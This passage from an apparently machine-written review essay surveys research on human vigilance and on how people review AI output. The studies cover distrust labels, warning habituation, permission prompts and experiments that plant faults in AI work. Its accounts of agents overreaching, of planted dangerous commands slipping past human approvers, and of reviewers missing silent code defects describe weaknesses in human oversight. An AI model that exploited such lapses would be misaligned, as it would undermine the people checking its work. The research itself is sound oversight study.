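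Some of the missed rare targets may have been seen, with the searcher pressing the wrong key. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times can press it again just as they notice the target. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared. Two years later Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder, more luggage-like pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button would therefore help when reviewers hastily approve obvious faults, but probably not when the faults are hard to find.

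Participants in these experiments adapted to how often they saw targets, and a rule that treats AI output as untrusted doesn't change that rate. Airports raise it by adding images of fake threats to the X-rays that screeners see.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to rely on. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the experiment. In a flight simulator, participants with no pilot training kept a moving target in position and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The participants had to notice when the system missed a malfunction and step in.

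When people monitored the engines themselves, they detected over 70 per cent of malfunctions. When automation took over the monitoring, its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the automation's failures, while those with changing reliability caught roughly four fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

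Without the other two tasks, participants detected failures well, whether or not the automation was consistent. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, conclude from this and later work that complacency is mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. An editor who has to check an AI draft while finishing their own article on deadline is in much the same position as participants doing all three tasks.

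Making the automated task harder to overlook doesn't seem to prevent complacency. Merritt and colleagues cite two failed attempts to do this by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen. Permission prompts may have the same weakness, since they also depend on putting a decision in front of the user. This evidence is only indirect, however, because a prompt, unlike a monitoring display, stops the work until someone answers.

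Distrust alone may not hold people's attention. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. It chose the wrong side in 7 per cent of cases on one day and 40 per cent on another. About every two minutes, a questionnaire asked participants what they had just been thinking about. They trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but the error rate had no significant effect on how often their minds wandered to unrelated matters. Such thoughts made up 30 per cent of answers in the first 10 minutes and 47 per cent in the last 10.

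This experiment was small and could have missed a real effect of reliability. Still, its result is some evidence against the idea that suspicion produces attention. The participants' attention drifted even though they had seen the autopilot fail repeatedly, which should be more persuasive than any written rule.

A more recent experiment separates the effects of long waits from those of long sessions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to speed, altitude, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it had followed a simple rule. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change, while cameras recorded their eyes.

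People responded more slowly and moved their eyes around the display less after longer waits. They blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which suggests they were growing less alert. Yet about 90 per cent of their answers were right, and neither longer waits nor more time on the task clearly reduced their accuracy.

The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks because Ficarella and colleagues excluded the changes that got no answer, about 10 per cent of the total. A supervisor who fails to respond may have missed the change, which is the failure that matters most in practice. Eye movements were also a poor guide to individual responses. Using eye movements from the six seconds before a change, a statistical model could tell slow responses from fast ones at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An employer who used a camera to identify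 inattentive reviewers this way would wrongly flag many attentive ones.

### Telling people, training them and holding them responsible

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on how people neglect machines that usually work. They found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

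This is the most direct statement in the laboratory literature about rules like those AP and Red Hat have adopted, and it goes against them. But "prevent" is a high standard. A rule that halved the number of missed faults would still be useful to an organisation, and some experiments did find that people made fewer errors.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors in a simulated flight task. Participants used an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong advice. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. This result favours making reviewers responsible for their work over labelling AI output as untrusted. It also suggests that the responsibility should cover the quality of the decision, since a reviewer accountable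 only for clicking "approve" can do that without reading anything.

In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for how they used the automation, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or it may be common among pilots who are careful anyway. The instruction may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. A similar reminder could also add little for a senior programmer whose name is already on every change.

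In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. Afterwards people followed wrong advice less often, but they overlooked just as many problems that the automation had failed to report. Pairs of people did no better than individuals at either. The training result makes sense, because reviewers can question advice they are given but have nothing to question when the automation misses a problem. With an AI system, people may learn to doubt a strange claim in a summary but not to ask which important facts the summary left out.

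In the most useful comparison for default distrust rules, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. All the participants knew the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it go wrong during training. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. Knowing only that the aid was fallible, which is roughly what people learn from a distrust label, had less effect.

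Even the participants who had experienced failures did not check everything. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Others had also checked too little but avoided the error. Because poor checking does not always lead to an error, a team can go a long time without an incident and wrongly conclude that its reviews are thorough.

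None of these experiments ran for months. Participants who expect to justify their decisions at the end of a laboratory session have good reason to believe they will be asked to. Reviewers at work soon learn whether anyone ever asks, and if nobody does, they may stop feeling responsible for following the rule.

### How much checking is enough?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a perfect monitor will miss some events. Researchers can call someone complacent only if they know how often that person should have looked.

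A supervisor can miss most faults without doing anything wrong. Suppose the supervisor has good reason to glance at a gauge only once every 30 seconds, because the other instruments are more important. If the gauge shows each fault for only 10 seconds, the supervisor will catch 33 per cent of them, about the same as the worse group in the 1993 experiment.

The objection seriously weakens that experiment. The results still show that people miss more failures when automation performs consistently, partly because they have other tasks to do. But the people who missed more weren't necessarily checking too little. The researchers had no standard for the right amount of checking, so the other group might have been checking too much. Collins raised a similar problem about Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who would have been more accurate if they had interfered less with the stronger AI.

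Merritt and colleagues add that it is circular to define complacency by the errors it supposedly causes, and that a heavy workload can draw attention away from automation even when people don't trust it. In their survey of 475 people, attitudes to monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check a machine in imagined situations, but general trust in machines did not. The survey measured intentions, so it is weak evidence about behaviour, but it fits the idea that trusting a machine less and checking it more are separate habits.

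The study by Bahner and her colleagues holds up best against the objection. Operators in their simulation had to look at a specific set of readings to confirm a diagnosis, so the researchers could compare what people checked with what they needed to check. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to Mackworth's test, at least for participants who only had the clock to watch, because they had no good reason to look anywhere else. It hardly applies to Ficarella and colleagues, who measured slower responses and didn't claim that anyone had checked too little.

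Skitka's accountability experiment showed that accountable participants made fewer errors, but not that the others were negligent. That depends on how much those participants' other work was worth, which the number of errors doesn't measure.

Organisations that adopt a distrust rule have the same problem. "Treat all output as untrusted" doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a two-line email or a change to a payment system, so nobody can tell when a reviewer has fallen short. A list of required checks, such as opening every changed file and running every test, would provide a standard like Bahner's, but someone would still have to work out which checks are worth the time.

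### From dials to drafts

The half-hour decline is probably the finding that transfers least well to people who review AI text or code. Mackworth's pointer skipped a step and moved on, so anyone who looked away missed the signal for good, whereas a wrong date in a draft stays on the page. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Sensitivity also seems most likely to fall when events arrive every couple of seconds and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory, which is unlike reading a pull request.

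Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better in vigilance tasks when they control the pace, as reviewers usually can. They also cite a study in which mammogram readers did not get worse at spotting signs of cancer over time. Reading mammograms resembles reviewing a draft much more than watching a clock does. But the stakes are also far higher than in most laboratory tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the result was due to the pace.

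A draft is also less monotonous than a clock face. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources of signals. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but they still missed many signals. A reviewer whose performance stays level all afternoon may therefore have been missing things the whole time.

Control over the pace also creates a risk that reviewers will skim, which Mackworth's participants could not do because they could not speed up the clock. The people searching for tools in Wolfe's pictures set their own pace too, and they gave up early when tools were rare. The low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely than the vigilance decrement to carry over to AI review, especially for reviewers with a long queue.

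The finding about competing tasks should also apply to reviewing AI output. Few people do this as their only job, and those who do may be less prone to complacency but more bored. A programmer who supervises several agents while writing code has more demands on their attention than the participants in the flight simulator did.

Laboratory signals are also much simpler than real faults. Mackworth's participants knew what a skip looked like, and the people searching for tools knew what tools looked like. A reviewer of AI code may be looking for an invented package, a missing permission check or a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, and can't keep all these possibilities in mind at once. Someone can read such code with full attention and still not recognise the fault. The attention experiments don't include this difficulty, so they probably understate how hard the reviewer's job is.

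The biggest limitation of these studies is their short duration. The longest sessions described here lasted a few hours, and most participants were volunteers with little at stake. Researchers have shown that attention can fade within an hour and that people can come to neglect a consistent machine within 20 minutes, but they have not followed the same people through a hundred working days with an AI system that is nearly always right.

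## Experiments on warnings and labels attached to AI output

The easiest way to apply a default distrust rule is to print it beside the output, as chatbot makers do when they warn under every answer that the AI can make mistakes. Researchers can test such a label by showing people the same output with and without it. These experiments give a fair idea of what a label does the first few times someone reads it. The best evidence on what it does after someone has seen it hundreds of times comes from older research on computer security warnings.

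### One sentence of warning

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 online workers for two kinds of task: answering a pair of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimating how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

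One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least sure of. The last group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
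|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting mostly made people more likely to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than the disclaimer did, but it also made people reject more of the right advice. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d′* from signal detection theory, barely rose, from about 0.3 to 0.4. With the disclaimer, it rose to about 0.7, because people rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

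The difference matters most when an AI system is usually right. Suppose people initially disagree with 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates in the table, highlighting would stop them from accepting 18 wrong pieces but also 126 right ones, so they would rely on the AI less but make 108 more mistakes. At these rates, highlighting reduces mistakes only if more than about 44 per cent of the disputed advice is wrong.

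The disclaimer's good result is encouraging but fragile. People who saw it accepted wrong advice less often, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p-value 0.05). They also rejected right advice less often, but that difference could easily be chance (p-value 0.2). Bo and colleagues rely on a ratio, the share of right advice accepted divided by the share of wrong advice accepted, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p-value 0.04). They compared this ratio with the advice-alone group's twelve times, across three interventions and several ways of scoring the tasks. Only this comparison was significant, which is not far from what chance would produce in twelve tries.

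The result did not hold on the jar task. There, the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright (21 per cent did, down from 32), but they also adopted fewer good ones (39 per cent, down from 47, though that fall could be chance). This looks more like caution than better judgement. None of the three interventions significantly improved the final answers on either task.

It is also unclear what "verify" meant to the participants, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. They could only rethink the advice, and those who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on it than those who didn't. A reviewer at work can open the source document or run the code, so the disclaimer might help more there. However, participants answered only four questions in about ten minutes, and wrong advice was as common as right advice on the logic questions. They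 never saw the long run of correct output that tempts a reviewer to stop checking. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would stay effective over long use.

### Vague warnings and specific ones

Other tests of general warnings have mostly been disappointing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, an intervention about AI's sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they then read.

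Signal detection theory suggests that this is because a warning that applies equally to every sentence doesn't show readers which ones to doubt. It can lead people to object more often, but it gives them no new way to tell sound claims from faulty ones. If the disclaimer in the LSAT experiment did improve people's judgement, it must have done so by making them think harder, which is hard to reconcile with how little extra time they took.

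A more specific warning shows people where to look for errors. The same review describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, they became better at verifying its errors and deciding when to rely on it. An organisation could similarly tell staff that its AI system often gets dates or package names wrong, if someone has measured where the faults are. The review describes the evidence for such targeted warnings as promising but still limited.

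### When the label only says "AI"

Some labels say only that an AI system produced the work, on the assumption that people will know to be careful. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could easily work out the fair score. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had, then asked each teacher to grade the work.

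The AI label did not make teachers more accurate or more inclined to intervene. When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, and those who believed it came from an AI system ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, a 22 per cent larger error under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label. That difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

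The reason teachers deferred to a harsh AI grader is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They collected these ratings after the teachers had graded, so teachers who left a score unchanged may have rated the grader more favorably to justify that decision.

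On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubted that it was ethical. People can evidently have a low opinion of AI graders and still leave a particular AI score unchanged.

This experiment is good evidence that we shouldn't expect the word "AI" to put people on guard. It is weaker evidence against a rule telling people to distrust AI output, because nobody told the teachers to treat the AI's score as unverified. AP gives its journalists that instruction about AI output. The experiment also can't show how the label affects false alarms, because the teachers never saw a correct score.

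Experiments with programmers have had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 laboratory study of 28 developers, who could not reliably recognise machine-generated code on their own. When the researchers told them that code was generated, they searched and verified more, and they repaired it better. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a small revision to some code. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

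The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. Someone repairing a program must work out what it does, and a label may prompt them to look further, while someone who only has to accept or reject a revision can decide after a glance. Most reviewers' work is closer to accepting or rejecting a revision, so the larger experiment is more relevant as well as more reliable.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to study the same question. Its researchers planted faults in code that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool called CodeForgeAI. Other reviewers saw the same passages without the label. Reviewers who saw the label took longer but did not examine the code more closely. If reviews slow down after a manager introduces a label, reviewers are therefore not necessarily finding more faults.

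### Can a disclaimer raise trust?

A disclaimer could backfire if readers take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty and trust the output more. People often trust a mechanic more for saying "I might be wrong about the gearbox", and Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers can have the same effect.

Todkar asked 52 people to each rate about ten short paragraphs on finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in plain or bold type, or in a banner at the top. The evidence that disclaimers raise trust comes from some participants' answers to open questions. One said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

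The ratings don't support the claim, because Todkar doesn't compare trust in the AI paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. The disclaimer also described those paragraphs as "general information about AI systems", so participants may have been rating the paragraphs' topic rather than their source.

Another set of ratings is hard to interpret. Todkar asked participants how much the disclaimer had influenced each opinion, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for disclaimers in bold type and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. A missing disclaimer can't have influenced anyone, so the question must have measured something else. Todkar also suggests that people have learned to overlook banners, but the study did not test repetition, and the evidence is a score of 3.11 for banners on the AI paragraphs, only 0.01 below the score for no disclaimer.

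What Todkar's participants described may well happen to some people, but it hasn't been shown to be a general effect. The LSAT experiment suggests the opposite, since people who saw the disclaimer found the advice less helpful and accepted less of the wrong advice.

The more ordinary danger is that a label has no effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* and found that the labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. But a persuasive message can be true, so readers who ignored the label weren't necessarily missing a fault.

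### When the same warning keeps coming back

All the label experiments found so far that measured faults or wrong advice took place in a single session. The closest substitute for longer experiments is research on security warnings, which has tracked people's reactions over days and weeks.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Vance, Kirwan and colleagues then followed 15 people through a five-day working week (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). Each day the participants lay in a scanner and saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, while a camera tracked their eyes. Some of the software pictures were new each day, so the researchers could tell habituation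 from tiredness by comparing reactions to new and repeated pictures.

Attention again fell sharply at the second viewing. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each repeat, or about 0.75 over four viewings. A night without warnings restored roughly 0.4, about half of the day's loss, so people started each day slightly less attentive than the day before.

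Vance and colleagues regard this as an automatic response of the brain rather than deliberate carelessness. If they are right, a manager who scolds reviewers for no longer seeing the banner is asking them to control something they don't notice.

Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the others varied by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing on the screen. People's eye movements fell off about a third more slowly with each repeat of a changing warning, but they recovered no more overnight than with the unchanging warnings.

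Vance and colleagues tested whether people obey warnings, which eye movements don't show, in a three-week trial with 102 students. The students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and the instructions warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

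Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a default distrust rule in daily use. The students were given a clear instruction, were tested on whether they understood it and faced a possible penalty. They saw only about five notices a day. At the start they refused 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who saw a changing design.

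Some of this decline may be recalibration rather than habituation. No harm came to anyone who installed a risky app, so students could reasonably have concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that it applied equally to both groups. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end must therefore have begun with the design of the notice, although students who ignored more warnings also had more chances to learn that nothing bad followed. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing notices could be recalibration, slower habituation or boredom with the task.

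Risky permissions were easier for the students to spot than faults in AI output are for reviewers. More than a third of the notices the students saw listed a risky permission, and spotting one took only a few seconds of reading. Reviewers of a good AI system see few faults and must work much harder to find each one, so their rate of checking could fall further than the students' rate of refusal did.

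In another respect, the comparison is too harsh on AI labels. The notice contained the information students needed for their decision, so a student who stopped reading it could not know what the app would do. A banner saying that AI output may be wrong gives a reviewer no new information after the first day. Reviewers can stop noticing it and still check every figure out of habit, or because their name goes on the result. Habituation to the banner therefore shows that it no longer works as a reminder, but not that reviewers have stopped checking.

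Habituation to a label is more serious when the label sometimes carries new information. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same message box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14 per cent noticed immediately. If an organisation uses its usual banner to announce a dangerous fault in its AI system, few reviewers may read the announcement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* raises a similar concern about software projects where nearly every change carries an AI label. Such a label no longer helps reviewers decide where to look, and they see it so often that they may not notice when it is missing.

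## Experiments that plant errors in AI work

In three experiments published between August and November 2026, researchers planted errors in AI work to measure how often software testers, programmers and doctors caught them. None of the experiments compared people given a rule to distrust AI output by default with people who weren't, so they show how well people check AI work but not how much such a rule helps.

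### One dangerous command

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

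Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The automated check, which looks for destructive or irreversible actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

People stopped about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Because they missed most of the commands even early on, the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 179 testers would have refused the command instead of 143.

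Attention may already have declined somewhat before the early figure was measured. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the early group had already answered, and people's attention to security warnings drops sharply at the second viewing. Testers who already used coding agents would also have brought their habits with them. So the study can't separate people who never read permission prompts from people who stopped reading them months ago, and a rule meant to keep people careful might help those who stopped much more than those who never started.

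The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also less certain than it looks. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything immediately get through more prompts in an hour than those who read each command, so hasty testers may have been more common in the late group. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

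The company also did not publish the testers' false alarm rate. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers did the same, a catch rate of 14 per cent means some of them noticed the danger, but a rate of 5 per cent is hardly better than refusing prompts at random. The automated check's 89 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands it would have blocked.

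The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own files might do better. But people who know they're being evaluated usually take more care, so it isn't clear which way the setting distorts the result.

Anthropic also published the study as part of its case for changing its own product. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) readily accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But Willison points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, chiefly those about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Even if the study were considerably biased, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent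 is low enough to show that people miss most of the commands, but the exact size of the automated check's lead over them might be wrong.

These testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding their review to the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to just 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is a reasonable precaution, since examining one risky change is a different task from answering a long series of prompts. But the study provides no evidence of how well an engineer would do at it.

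### When reviewing is the whole job

People caught far more in two smaller experiments where their only task was to review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests and 8 per cent of the safe ones.

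In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task called for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching actions and 6 per cent of the actions the task required.

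These catch rates are three to four times as high as the testers'. Faults were much more common here, and participants weren't also coding. Either difference could explain the gap, and the experiments can't separate their effects.

Some misses had more to do with the prompt than the reviewer. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reader of the prompt has no reason to refuse.

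When volunteers could also see the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they caught 68 per cent of unsafe requests. When the same facts were arranged to show what the action would do, they caught 76 per cent, although the difference could be due to chance. They took about 33 seconds over a typical decision, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and refused 14 per cent of the safe requests. Their catch rate rose much more than their false alarm rate, so they were both more cautious and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

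Yan's results also show that a miss isn't always a lapse in attention. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They may well have read both requests and thought the phone call was a good idea.

Another 35 people in the same experiment wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, in effect a mild rule of distrust. Yet they blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, and when the assistant asked about such an action, they approved it two times out of three.

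People who had asked for the chance to check did not then check strictly. This does not show that writing the rules made them careless, because Yan recruited some of this group separately and the two designs differed in several ways.

### Code that looks fine

Programmers who review an agent's code usually have more information than a one-line prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether they use that information, starting with interviews of 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI.

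The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The first half describes recalibration, but the second sounds more like complacency, and the speaker moved from one to the other without noticing. Some interviewees knew when they were cutting corners, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another admitted they might not realise they were doing it when busy. A third became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

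In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that passed the automatic tests despite a silent defect, and one that visibly failed them. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. This warning is a mild distrust label, but every participant received it, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect.

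One silent defect was in a program that added up members' bills. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the total came to zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on the billing task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

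In 37 of the 43 failures, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, so they would have satisfied a rule that simply told them to check the code. In 23 of these, they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five they tested for a specific problem that wasn't there, in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't understand what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the remaining six failures, participants ran only the required tests.

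In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same pattern among 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating something that should be true while a program runs. They were right about 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Reviewers' confidence therefore appears to be a poor measure of how well they have checked.

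Eye tracking did not reliably show whether people had caught a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's eyes made fewer stops per minute on the tasks where they fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Time was a stronger clue. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keyboard activity would be a poor way for employers to judge reviewers.

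The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. A single success may be enough to make people less careful again.

The numbers don't quite support that explanation. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed about 40 per cent of these defects, so 12 out of 24 is only a small improvement. And if the effect of the failure had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40 per cent instead of dropping to 9 per cent. The difference between the two groups remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but only six people supplied those 11 results. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

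Participants improved more after the researchers showed them, between the two rounds, the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain some of this, and so may suspicion of the experiment itself, since one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Still, the result suggests that reviewers would do better if they found out about the faults they had approved.

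### A heart-sound AI that got worse

Silent defects are hard to spot one at a time, and experiments with doctors suggest that repeated failures are no easier to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

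Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, lowered an AI's accuracy in stages. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and never in the fourth. The fourth block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

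Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. This doesn't show that they were paying less attention, because the share of wrong recommendations also rose. Someone who accepted 84 per cent of correct recommendations and rejected 58 per cent of wrong ones throughout would show the same fall. In the last block every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58 per cent is also the share of wrong recommendations that participants caught, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

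Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, even though it had just given them ten wrong answers in a row. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer. There was no sign that this helped, although many researchers recommend it to stop people from anchoring on the machine, and Schlicker and colleagues had predicted a benefit. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This gap is less than twice its standard error, so judging first may not have done any harm.

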